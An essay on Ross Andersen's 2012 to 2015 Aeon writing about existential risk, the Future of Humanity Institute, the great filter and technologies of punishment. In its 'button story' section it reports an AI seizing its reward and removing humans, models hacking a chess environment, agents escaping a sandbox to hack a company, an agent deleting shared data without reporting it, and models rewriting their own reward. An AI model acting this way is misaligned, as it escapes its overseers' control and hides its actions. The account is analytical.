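# Ross Andersen at Aeon: how a new magazine covered existential risk, 2012 to 2015

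## Andersen, Aeon and the Future of Humanity Institute up to 2012

The journalist Ross Andersen wrote and edited for Aeon, an online magazine of essays that launched in London in 2012, until he left for The Atlantic in 2015. Some of his longest pieces there, beginning with "Omens" in February 2013, drew on the work of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at Oxford University that studied how humanity might end and what it might become if it survived. Andersen had published an interview with the institute's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, six months before Aeon launched.

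### The institute and its vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would count, even if billions of people lived under it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that accelerating technology might be bringing humankind to a critical phase, in which machine intelligence and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would join nuclear war as threats. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The word was coined after most of Andersen's Aeon essays were published, but Bostrom was already reasoning along those lines.

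Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. Some transhumanists hope for mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it runs there. FHI's researchers called the technical project whole brain emulation. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field.

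Bostrom came to existential risk through transhumanism. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* that he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and belonged to the Extropians, an online group that hoped to defeat ageing and death. By 2003 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist, gave the university more than £70 million, its largest donation until then, and a small part of the money paid for FHI. The first grant covered a few people for three years.

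According to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute began with three salaried researchers besides its director. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and another Extropian, was one of them. Toby Ord, a computer scientist who had turned to philosophy, was also an early recruit, and Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for promoting nanotechnology, joined in 2011. The group's first large project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of enhancing human cognition. In 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which led to a technical roadmap in 2008. That year Bostrom also co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that ranged from asteroids to totalitarianism. Money was short, and Sandberg concedes that the staff did some of their research mainly to meet grant requirements.

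Artificial intelligence became central to FHI's work only gradually. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and circulated an early manuscript of the book there. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Sandberg, who stayed until the institute closed in April 2024, warns that his history of it is neither unbiased nor complete. This matters more for his judgements of FHI's importance than for his dates and staff lists.

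### The Atlantic interview, March 2012

Andersen was then in charge of science at the Los Angeles Review of Books. He was also a correspondent for The Atlantic and wrote for The Economist. An early biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ross D. Andersen*, gives his main interests as cosmology, space exploration, nature and the philosophy of technology. It lists articles he wrote, including pieces on automated surveillance, asteroid mining and radical life extension.

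In "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction", which The Atlantic published on 6 March, Andersen (2012) first asked Bostrom why anyone should spend money on improbable future disasters while people are suffering now. Bostrom started from the moral premise that a life counts the same whenever it takes place, just as most people think it counts the same wherever it takes place. If humanity survives, its descendants might last for billions of years and settle billions of solar systems, and they would vastly outnumber the people alive today. With a trillion possible future people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average, and Bostrom had far more than a trillion in mind. By this reasoning, even a very small reduction in the risk outweighs ending poverty or curing malaria.

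Bostrom put all this conditionally, and his conclusion depends mostly on the condition. Someone who thinks that we owe a great deal to people who will exist, but nothing to people who merely might, can accept every figure and still reject the conclusion. It is also hard to know which actions would lower the risk by one in a million. Bostrom mentioned faster vaccine development, stocked refuges and research on how to control a machine more intelligent than its makers, but above all he wanted more analysis to find out which risks were largest and what would reduce them.

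He thought natural hazards were a smaller worry than future technologies. Humans have survived about a hundred thousand years of asteroids and supervolcanoes, but they have no track record with technologies that do not exist yet. If, for example, natural hazards carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, the odds of humans lasting a thousand centuries would be about one in 23,000 (0.99 to the power of 1,000).

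Andersen asked about a limit on what humanity's survival so far can show about the dangers it has faced, a problem Bostrom had written about as an observation selection effect. Someone who fishes a pond with a net that cannot catch large fish will learn nothing about the largest fish in it. Similarly, any species that checks its record will find that it has survived, however dangerous its past was, because an extinct species cannot check. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had looked for a way round this problem in the case of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. They compared when the Earth formed with when other Earth-like planets did. If such collapses were frequent, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth did not form especially early.

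Bostrom also explained the doomsday argument, which applies similar reasoning to the future. Suppose it is equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. About 100 billion have lived so far. If you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance of having your particular place in the sequence is one in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, and one in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion. Your position is a thousand times likelier with the smaller total, so the probability of that total rises from 50 per cent to about 99.9 per cent. Bostrom said he was not at all sure that the argument was valid. Its weak point is the assumption of a random draw, and he told Andersen that the deep questions of method were unresolved.

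Andersen then cited a figure from one of Bostrom's papers, in which experts put the total existential risk for the century at around 10 to 20 per cent, and said he could not be alone in thinking it high. Bostrom replied by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white or grey, but a black one would be a discovery that ruins whoever makes it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons happened to need rare materials. If people could have made one by baking sand in a microwave oven, he said, civilisation would presumably have been doomed. The comparison explains why a person might worry, but it provides no basis for estimating the risk at 10 per cent or any other number.

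In the near term, Bostrom worried most about synthetic biology, since anyone could download the gene sequence of smallpox and machines that print DNA were improving. His longer-term worry was artificial intelligence. He did not want to halt technology, partly because so many forces push it forward, and partly because he thought never reaching "vastly better ways of being" would itself be an existential catastrophe. The second reason is transhumanist, and people who are content with roughly the present human condition have less cause to see a permanent plateau as a disaster.

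Gizmodo reprinted the interview's opening answers under the title *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* The blog kottke.org quoted the interview in a post with the same title, whose author wondered whether alien civilisations fall silent because each stumbles on the same fatal discovery.

Near the end, Andersen asked about novels and films. Bostrom thought most of them misleading, because a good story needs a hero and an evil enemy, and usually a human victory. He advised people to consider existential risk in abstract terms and not through vivid scenarios, but Andersen's essays for Aeon used such scenarios.

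### A magazine without advertising

Paul and Brigid Hains, an Australian couple living in London, put Aeon online in September 2012, ahead of an official launch set for 1 October. The trade site Journalism.co.uk covered the plans that month in *New digital magazine AEON will 'delve behind the news'*. Aeon would publish one free piece every weekday under five headings: world views, nature and cosmos, being human, living together and "oceanic feeling". Brigid Hains, the editor, thought a writer needed at least 1,200 to 1,500 words to go behind the news. Some pieces might run to 6,000 or 7,000 words, and she set no upper limit because she wanted to see whether readers would finish them. The pages had no advertising, and the designers wanted the screen to look calm.

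In Frost Magazine's *Brigid Hains On The Launch of Aeon*, Hains, who had trained as an environmental historian, said that people were questioning their own and their society's values, and that she and Paul wanted a place for open debate about it. They planned to invest heavily for the first year or so, build a following, and then look for revenue, perhaps from small payments per article or from live events. Under this plan, Aeon could for a while run a very long essay on a subject that was not in the news.

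That autumn, Hains told a panel on long-form publishing that only 4 per cent of Aeon's audience came through search engines. She had turned down advice to write headlines for search engines, and relied instead on a growing community and on social sites, including Reddit. The figure indicates that people mostly found Aeon's essays because someone had shared them, though it doesn't show how large the audience was.

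### Andersen's part in it

Andersen first appears in Aeon's history as a contributor, when Hains told Frost Magazine about a forthcoming essay by the "young science writer". By December 2013 he was a senior editor, the title LAist's *What can California's ancient bristlecone pines tell us about climate change?* (2013) used to introduce him. Aspen Ideas' *Ross Andersen*, a later biography, lists him as deputy editor before he moved to The Atlantic in 2015. *Ross Andersen tapped as The Atlantic deputy editor* (Thompson, 2019) dates the move to June. The Longform podcast released an interview with him that July that was largely about Aeon, though he may have recorded it before he changed jobs.

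Andersen's editing is harder to establish than his writing. The show notes from Longform (2015) list Aeon essays by other people that came up in the conversation, such as Mary H.K. Choi's "Zapped" and Caleb Scharf's "Are We Alone?", but without an editing credit for Andersen. The list also includes his own essays "The Vanishing Groves" and "Exodus".

Andersen described the work in 2016 in The Open Notebook's *A Day in the Life of Ross Andersen*. He wrote that he had made his name at Aeon with very long essays, and that at The Atlantic he missed thinking about a subject for months while "the little connections" emerged. Astronomy was the closest he had to a regular beat. He remembered Aeon as a small magazine with a fantastic culture, and still read its newsletter in the mornings.

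### "The Vanishing Groves"

The essay Hains had advertised came out in October 2012. It is about the bristlecone pine, a squat, gnarled tree that grows in the high, dry mountains of the American West. According to LAist, Andersen trekked through cold and snow to reach the groves in California's White Mountains. The oldest tree he described, known as Methuselah, was more than 4,800 years old.

Andersen opened the essay by comparing cutting down forests to burning libraries, since both destroy a record of the past, in a passage quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *The life of trees…*. The comparison is close to literal for a bristlecone, which adds a ring each year. Near the tree line, the thickness of the ring depends on temperature, so researchers can read past climates from the wood. Elsewhere, Andersen moved from tree rings to the old suspicion of forests in Greek myth, the Old Testament, Dante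 and Descartes. The Dish's *A Tree Older Than Christ* (2012) excerpted a passage in which he tried to imagine a mind that had watched hundreds of human generations pass, and admitted how hard that is. Five thousand years is easier to picture as the age of a tree that was a sapling when Egyptians were building the pyramids.

Andersen based the warning in his essay on a measurement by Matthew Salzer, a tree-ring researcher in Arizona. Salzer noticed in 2005 that bristlecones near the tree line had grown faster over the previous half-century than in any other fifty-year stretch of the past 3,700 years. *Trees and forests are repositories of time*, a summary by Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, quotes Andersen's account of the finding. Andersen argued that the fast growth was a bad sign, because the species lives so long by keeping to places too cold and dry for its pests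 and rivals. As the mountains warm, the trees can retreat uphill only as far as the summit. He wrote that people once cleared particular forests with axes and fire, but that their exhaust now threatens trees nobody meant to harm.

Andersen's reasoning about the bristlecones resembles what Bostrom had told him in March about natural and man-made dangers, although the loss of a tree species is not an existential risk. The trees had survived for thousands of years, but that offered little assurance that they would survive a new hazard.

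Readers began discussing the essay on the link-sharing site MetaFilter on 17 October, in a thread titled *The vanishing groves* (2012). Several praised the writing, and one who had visited the groves on a plant science trip found it hard to imagine that the trees might all be dead within a few generations. Another thought the article was very long for the point it made.

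## "Omens", February 2013: extinction, AI and the far future

Andersen spent a week in Oxford in December 2012 with Bostrom and his colleagues, and Aeon published his account, "Omens", on 25 February 2013. It opens with a fossil thigh bone from a local quarry, which an Oxford professor, Robert Plot, received as a gift in 1676. Plot thought it was the bone of a giant who had died in the biblical flood, but it came from a dinosaur, Megalosaurus. Andersen treated such bones as omens because they are evidence that the Earth's dominant animals can go extinct.

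### Why asteroids and nuclear war rank low

Bostrom's ranking of risks depends on the difference between a disaster that kills most people and one that kills everybody. Astronomers would probably see a large asteroid coming, and he expected governments to make an all-out effort to deflect it. A supervolcano would be harder to stop. Andersen wrote that the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, reduced humanity to a few thousand breeding pairs about 70,000 years ago. Modern societies depend on more fragile technology than hunter-gatherers did, but there are now far more people, living in more parts of the world. Archaeologists have since questioned how badly Toba hurt our ancestors, which strengthens Bostrom's case if they are right. Some people seem to have lived through the eruption comfortably on the South African coast.

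Survivors would then have to rebuild. Bostrom worried that they might lack easily reached coal and oil, but even a recovery that took 100,000 years would be "a brief pause on cosmic time scales". Andersen thought recovery could be faster, and cited research suggesting that fewer than a hundred people settled the Americas. Calling such a collapse a pause is a moral judgement as well as a prediction. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive when disaster strikes would rank the risks by likelihood and deaths, which would move nuclear war up the list.

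Andersen argued that the world's nuclear arsenals could burn every large city but could not target every person. To kill everyone, a war would have to cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight and kills crops. He doubted that the soot would rise that high, because oil fires in Kuwait burned for ten months and little of their smoke reached the stratosphere. Kuwait may be a poor guide, because scattered oil wells do not burn like a city, and in 2017 smoke from Canadian wildfires did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and lifted it further. Still, even a famine that killed billions would probably leave survivors somewhere.

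As in the Atlantic interview, Bostrom worried more about new technologies. Andersen's nearer-term example was biology, where small groups might soon be able to alter or invent pathogens, but he gave far more space to artificial intelligence.

### The oracle and its button

Andersen's main guide to AI was the institute's Daniel Dewey, a former Google software engineer. Dewey saw no reason to think the human brain was the upper limit of intelligence. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and they are bad at probability. His colleague Stuart Armstrong added that the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is tiny, yet humans number 7 billion while chimpanzees are endangered.

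A more intelligent machine need not share human feelings. Bostrom advised thinking of it as something like a hurricane, strong but indifferent. Dewey thought that almost any goal would be incompatible with human existence if a powerful enough system pursued it without limit, because the system would put the Earth's matter and energy to other uses. Even a machine with the goal of maximising human happiness might decide to keep everyone permanently drugged.

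Dewey asked Andersen to imagine an oracle AI, which might seem safer because it only answers questions and cannot act on the world directly. This one learns by reinforcement, meaning it adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Its owners press a button on its side whenever it solves an engineering problem. They want correct answers, but its goal is to collect as many button presses as possible over the entire future.

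While the oracle is weak, correct answers are the best way to get its button pressed, so it gives excellent ones. People come to rely on it and tell it more about the world. Eventually they ask for something difficult, such as a treatment for a rare disease, and build what it describes without fully understanding the design. The design gives the oracle a way to act on its own. It takes over the button, presses it continuously and removes anything that might interfere, including people.

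Good behaviour in tests proves little in this story, because an honest oracle and a button-seeking one would give the same answers as long as honesty served the second one's goal. But the argument assumes that the machine cares about the button itself, plans far ahead, understands its own situation and at some point judges that it can win. Training might instead produce a system that cares about answering well, or one with a collection of habits and no long-range goal.

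Andersen then imagined sealing the oracle in a mountain vault, allowing it to answer only "yes" or "no", and resetting it after every question. Dewey replied that its owners would still be putting a very intelligent enemy in a cage. To be useful, the oracle needs information about the world, which it might use to work out where it is and that people have reset it before. It also affects the outside world, because its owners act on its answers. They could restrict it further, but it would be useless if it received no information or if nobody used its answers.

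### The button story in late 2026

Andersen guessed that computer science might be "10 paradigm-shifting insights" away from artificial general intelligence, which he defined as a system that can achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, as a brain does, only better. Each insight, he thought, could take an Einstein. Less than fourteen years later, AI systems have covered much of that distance. Companies use them as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof came via Anthropic's model Claude and was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

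Much of the progress came from using a known technique, deep learning, on a far larger scale, though researchers also had new ideas. Andersen had asked Dewey about a recent deep-learning breakthrough by Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto. Dewey thought the work important, but was more impressed by a University of Alberta program that had learned a maze version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules. The leading models of 2026 combine deep learning with learning by trial and error, so Andersen and Dewey had each picked out one of the methods behind them.

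Researchers can now measure the part of Dewey's story that involves reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack it in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

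In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published a study of cheating in cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated, and when researchers asked them about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. The institute used another AI to spot the cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds because that monitor misses some cases.

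That same month, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security evaluation, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports. Of these cases, this is the most like an oracle escaping from its vault, although the agents had no evident plan beyond finding the test answers.

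Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The worst scores were 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA.

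These measurements support the first step of Dewey's argument, that systems that learn from reward look for routes their designers never intended, without any malice. The large gap between the best and worst models also suggests that reward hacking depends heavily on how developers train them, which Dewey's story barely allows for. None of these tests showed a model behaving well for a long time in order to seize control later. But a score of 0.8 per cent cannot rule that out, since Dewey's oracle would score close to zero until it was strong enough to stop cooperating.

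Laboratory studies come a little closer to the later steps. Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, then gave them a chance to alter the program that set their own reward. In a small fraction of trials a model did so, and in one example it gave itself a perfect score of 100 without telling the user. This is roughly the software equivalent of seizing the button, although the researchers had deliberately designed the tasks to lead towards it.

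In another Anthropic experiment, which The Decoder reported, researchers gave a model hints about cheating and trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, but it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined criminals. Safety training in ordinary conversation made it behave well there, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent. This partly supports Dewey's warning about good behaviour, because a model can pass one kind of test and fail another, whether or not it is hiding anything.

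Researchers have to look beyond a model's answers to find out why it behaves well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing AI whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Its scores on the original levels could not have revealed the mistake. Their own method gives models contrasting beliefs to test how far the models act on what they think earns reward.

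### The great filter and the hope for a dead Mars

Over dinner, Bostrom told Andersen he hoped that NASA's Curiosity rover would fail to find signs that Mars had once supported life. His reasoning starts with the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. Researchers at the institute thought a civilisation with self-copying probes could settle the galaxy in less than a million years. Many planets are far older than the Earth, so someone should have done it already. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where all the aliens were, and the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had wondered about it earlier.

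Robin Hanson, a research associate at the institute, concluded that something must stop dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. He called it the great filter. It might be behind us, if life hardly ever begins or gets beyond single cells, or ahead of us, if technological civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Bostrom cared most about whether it was behind or ahead of us.

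A calculation with invented numbers shows why finding life on Mars would be bad news. Suppose the barrier is equally likely to lie ahead of us or behind us. If it lies ahead, life probably starts easily, so the chance of independent life on Mars might be 20 per cent. If it lies behind us, the origin of life may well be the hard step, so the chance might be 1 per cent. The probability that the barrier lies ahead and Mars has life is then 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, and the probability that the barrier lies behind us and Mars has life is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Finding life would therefore raise the probability that the barrier lies ahead to 0.10 / 0.105, or about 95 per cent. Ruling out life there completely would lower it only to about 45 per cent.

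The result depends on the assumption that life on Mars is twenty times more likely if the barrier is ahead. If the hard step was evolving complex animals, microbes might be common in either case, and finding some would change little. A fossil with a backbone would be much worse, because it would mean that complex animals had evolved twice in one solar system. The argument also requires that the Martian life arose independently of ours, since meteorites can carry material between planets. A barrier ahead need not be deadly. Hanson told Andersen that interstellar travel might simply be too difficult, or that advanced civilisations might prefer to stay at home.

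Three of the institute's researchers later argued that the silence needs no special explanation. In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord objected to the usual practice of multiplying one best guess for each step towards a civilisation. In their simplified example, there are nine steps, each with a probability between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every step gives one civilisation per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, which makes an empty galaxy seem almost impossible. If each probability can instead fall anywhere in that range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because several of the probabilities may be low at once.

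"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses much wider ranges, based on the scientific literature, and puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per cent. An empty sky is therefore roughly what we should expect, and only weak evidence of a danger ahead. Finding life on Mars would still matter, because it would remove much of the uncertainty about how easily life begins.

Curiosity did not settle the question. In September 2025 NASA announced that its newer rover, Perseverance, had drilled into a Martian mudstone with spots of minerals that microbes often produce on Earth. Scientists called the spots a potential biosignature, since chemistry without life might also have produced them. To decide, they would probably need to study the sample in a laboratory on Earth, but in January 2026 the US Congress withdrew support for the existing plan to fetch it.

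### Toby Ord and the value of the future

On his last day in Oxford, Andersen visited Ord, who had founded Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge 10 per cent of their income to charity. Ord had studied how to do the most good with a donation, and the charity that ranked highest at the time distributed mosquito nets. Andersen asked whether preventing extinction was more pressing than ending poverty or disease. Ord said he was not sure and had been dividing his efforts between them, but he found it increasingly plausible that "existential risk is the biggest moral issue in the world".

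Andersen wrote that extinction would mean the loss of trillions of potential lives, but did not give an exact number. Our World in Data gets 9.1 trillion future births if a world of only a billion people lasts another 800,000 years, while Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates at least 100 trillion lives even if humanity never leaves the Earth. If 10 trillion lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would save 100 million lives on average, the number Andersen credits the eradication of smallpox with saving.

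The main objection to this calculation is that nobody can measure a change of one in 100,000 in the risk of extinction. Doctors could count smallpox cases until there were none, but a project to prevent extinction leaves no similar record. Its supporters could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, or even have made things worse, without finding out. Yet the number of future lives is so large that almost any guess at the probability produces a higher total than the one for mosquito nets.

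The philosopher David Thorstad raised a further difficulty in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023). Those trillions of people will live only if humanity survives the later centuries too. If the risk is the same in every century, eliminating this century's risk is worth, on average, just one extra century of human life. The argument for astronomical value therefore works only if the danger is high now and much lower later.

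By then Ord had defended such a view in *The Precipice* (2020), which argues that humanity entered an unusually dangerous period with the first atomic bomb and has to bring it to an end. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with one in ten from AI alone and only about one in 10,000 from all natural causes. These figures are his own rough judgements. He no longer hesitated to count existential risk among the most important moral issues of the time. Besides expected lives, he appealed to what we owe to people alive today and to the generations that built what we have.

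### Who linked to it

The Future of Humanity Institute posted the essay's opening on its website and called the piece "very popular". It cited links from kottke.org and the Long Now Foundation but gave no readership figures.

Most of those who shared the essay focused on what it said about AI. kottke.org, which had linked to Andersen's interview with Bostrom the week before, published *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, which quoted Dewey's story of the button in full and called it "the most harrowing thing I've read in months". io9's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid* said the thinkers in the essay considered AI far deadlier than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war. Dewey had been more cautious with Andersen, saying he was not sure AI was the biggest risk and calling it "a hypothesis we are holding lightly".

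Quartz's *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct* turned the essay into a list ordered from least to most frightening, starting with the bomb and ending with the great filter, and misattributed Dewey's words about the button to Bostrom. The Long Now Foundation quoted the essay's passage on the trillions of lives that extinction would prevent.

Paul Gilster, who writes a blog about interstellar travel, concentrated on the great filter in Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013) and left AI aside. He took the value of future lives as an argument for a strong space programme, with colonies that could survive a catastrophe on Earth. Colonies might well help against an asteroid or a plague, but they would do less against a superintelligence of the kind Dewey described, which could follow people into space.

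Readers on MetaFilter were less impressed. In *Is artificial intelligence more a threat to humanity than an asteroid?* (2013), one called the AI section a tired science-fiction cliché, and another thought resource depletion and pollution were much better reasons to worry. A third complained that Dewey's all-knowing black box skipped every earlier stage of development. This reader argued that people would first build machines less intelligent than themselves, and that building an oracle would require understanding the mind so well that humanity itself would change almost beyond recognition. Weaker machines did come first, which is why people can measure reward hacking today, but developers built them without gaining that understanding of the mind.

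## 2014: longer lives, harsher punishment and a city on Mars

In January 2014 Andersen interviewed three Oxford researchers about the future of prisons: the philosopher Rebecca Roache, the ethicist Hannah Maslen, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. Aeon published an edited transcript in March as "Hell on Earth". At the end of September it published "Exodus", Andersen's feature on Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars. The press covered both pieces and reported Musk's hopes fairly accurately, but several outlets described Roache, who was examining the ethics of thousand-year sentences, as a scientist working to make them possible.

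### Daniel Pelka and the thousand-year sentence

Roache had first written about the subject in August 2013, on the day a British court sentenced Daniel Pelka's mother and stepfather to life in prison, with a minimum of thirty years each. They had starved and beaten him until he died, aged four. In her blog post *Enhanced punishment*, Roache called the sentence "almost laughably inadequate", since the couple would have the food, clean living conditions and medical care they had denied the boy. She opposed the death penalty, and looked instead for technologies that could make prison more severe without making it inhumane. She also wrongly called thirty years the harshest sentence available, and later acknowledged that British judges can impose life without parole.

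Her simplest idea was life extension. If medicine could halt ageing, a life sentence might last for centuries. By the time she spoke to Andersen, Roache had noticed a difficulty, which she explained in a passage that the blog Afflictor excerpted. Most Americans on death row appeal for life imprisonment, so they apparently prefer a long time in prison to a short time followed by execution. Extending a murderer's life might therefore be a kindness. The inference is shaky, because a prisoner could prefer thirty more years to execution and still not want three hundred.

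Prison sentences could also become longer unintentionally. If everybody else had life-extending treatment, Roache told Andersen, withholding it from prisoners would mean denying them medical care. But if prisoners received it, a life sentence that a judge had expected to end with death at 80 would last far longer. The prisoner might also change so much that, on some philosophical accounts of identity, the state would be punishing a different person. Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"* quoted her example of someone who commits a crime at 40 and is still in prison at 940.

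Andersen then asked about changing a prisoner's sense of time. In the part of the interview that Gizmodo Australia reprinted, Roache answered that some drugs already distort it, so one could imagine a pill that made someone feel they were serving 1,000 years. She had found no prison that had slowed time as a punishment, though interrogators have used constant light to disorient people. The pill would have to slow a prisoner's sense of time a hundredfold to make a ten-year sentence feel like 1,000 years, and about 365,000-fold to do it in a single day. Merely coming away with the impression that 1,000 years had passed might be frightening, but it would involve much less suffering than living through 1,000 years of experience.

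With mind uploading, a criminal could actually experience a very long sentence in a short time. Roache's blog post borrowed an example from Bostrom, in which a computer runs a human-like mind a million times faster than a brain. At that speed, a thousand years would take about eight hours and 46 minutes (Bostrom gave eight and a half hours), and the thirty-year minimum in the Pelka case would take 16 minutes. Roache noted that this would cost taxpayers far less than guarding someone for centuries, but she had "serious doubts" that it would ever be practicable. Somebody would first have to establish that the upload was the same person as the criminal, because if it was only a copy, the state would be punishing a new mind that had not committed the murder.

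### What makes a sentence proportionate?

Retributivists believe criminals deserve punishment in proportion to the seriousness of their crimes. A state that could choose how long a punishment felt would have to decide how long was enough.

In *More cyborg justice* (2014), an exchange with a blogger who had criticised her, Roache described a test of whether a punishment matches a crime. People forced to suffer one or the other should split roughly evenly between them. She thought nobody would choose Daniel's fate over thirty years in prison, so by this measure the sentence was too light. A state with a time-slowing drug could keep lengthening the sentence until the choice became difficult. But a punishment as bad as torturing a small child to death would presumably be torture too. For the worst crimes, strict proportionality therefore conflicts with the ban on inhumane treatment, with or without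 new technology.

One way to avoid matching cruelty with cruelty is to require only that worse crimes receive longer sentences. But this rule doesn't settle how long any sentence should be, because 30 years for murder and one for burglary put the crimes in the same order as 3,000 years and 100. Something else has to limit the sentences, and until now the human lifespan has helped to do so.

David Wallace, commenting on Roache's original post, thought the technology was irrelevant because states can already increase suffering with whips, racks and starvation diets. Britain refuses to use them, he argued, so it has already given up the idea that punishment must hurt as much as the crime. Roache replied that there might still be room for greater severity before a punishment became torture. Luke Davies, in Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, argued that her examples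 amounted to torture. If a drug speeds up a prisoner's thoughts but not the world around him, he has almost nothing to perceive and is shut in with those thoughts. Sandberg replied that people adapt to hardship better than we expect, but he didn't favour harsher sentences either. He found rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from the public more plausible reasons for punishment, and extra suffering helps with neither.

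An uploaded murderer could serve a sentence and be free the same day, so the sentence would do nothing for public safety unless it also reformed the prisoner. Ordinary prison makes the criminal suffer and protects the public for the same number of years, so it is easy to overlook that these are separate purposes.

Andersen used Hitler as a test case, asking whether any crime would justify imprisoning him for ever if the Soviets had captured him alive and he could live indefinitely. Roache suggested one life term for every person killed in the Second World War. At thirty years for each of 60 million deaths, that comes to 1.8 billion years, which is still finite. She could imagine an eternal sentence only for a "supercrime", such as deliberately setting up a physics experiment that might create a black hole and destroy the planet and all future generations.

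This applies the reasoning of "Omens" about lost future lives to criminal law, but Roache's method again does not produce an eternal sentence. Thirty years for each of ten trillion lost lives would be a sentence of 300 trillion years. Only an infinite number of victims, or a reason to treat extinction as a different kind of crime, would justify an eternal one.

Near the end of the interview, Roache said people may regard prison as humane only because they are used to it. It might be kinder, she said, to alter someone's brain and release them than to lock them up for most of their life. She wanted to look at "today's punishments through the lens of the future".

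### How the story changed

The Daily Mail's version, which Sri Lanka's Sunday Times reprinted as *Could we condemn criminals to suffer for hundreds of years?*, attributed the idea of an artificial hell to "scientists at Oxford University". The phrase came from Andersen's introduction, as did the suggestion that private prison firms might develop time-slowing drugs. Roache had said that one could imagine developing a pill, but the Mail had her saying that society might not be far off developing one. The article mixed the interview with the angrier blog post from the previous summer. It left out her second thoughts about life extension, her doubts about uploading and her closing question about present-day prisons.

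Other outlets repeated the mistake. A headline that survives in The Gipster's *Prisoners 'could serve 1,000 year sentence in eight hours'* (2014) credited the claim to "a team of scientists". But a Slashdot summary, *Time Dilation Drug Could Let Heinous Criminals Serve 1,000 Year Sentences*, which drew 914 comments, correctly called them scholars. Corrections1's *Punishing inmates with eternal life in 'artificial hell'*, written for people who work in prisons, ended by asking readers whether eternal sentences were a good idea.

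Some journalists took more care. HuffPost UK's *In The Future Prisoners Could Be Made To Literally Serve 1,000 Year Sentences* warned that Roache's remarks could sound more definite out of context, and included her closing question. Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* used the interview to examine American prisons, where about 160,000 people were serving life sentences, 50,000 of them without parole.

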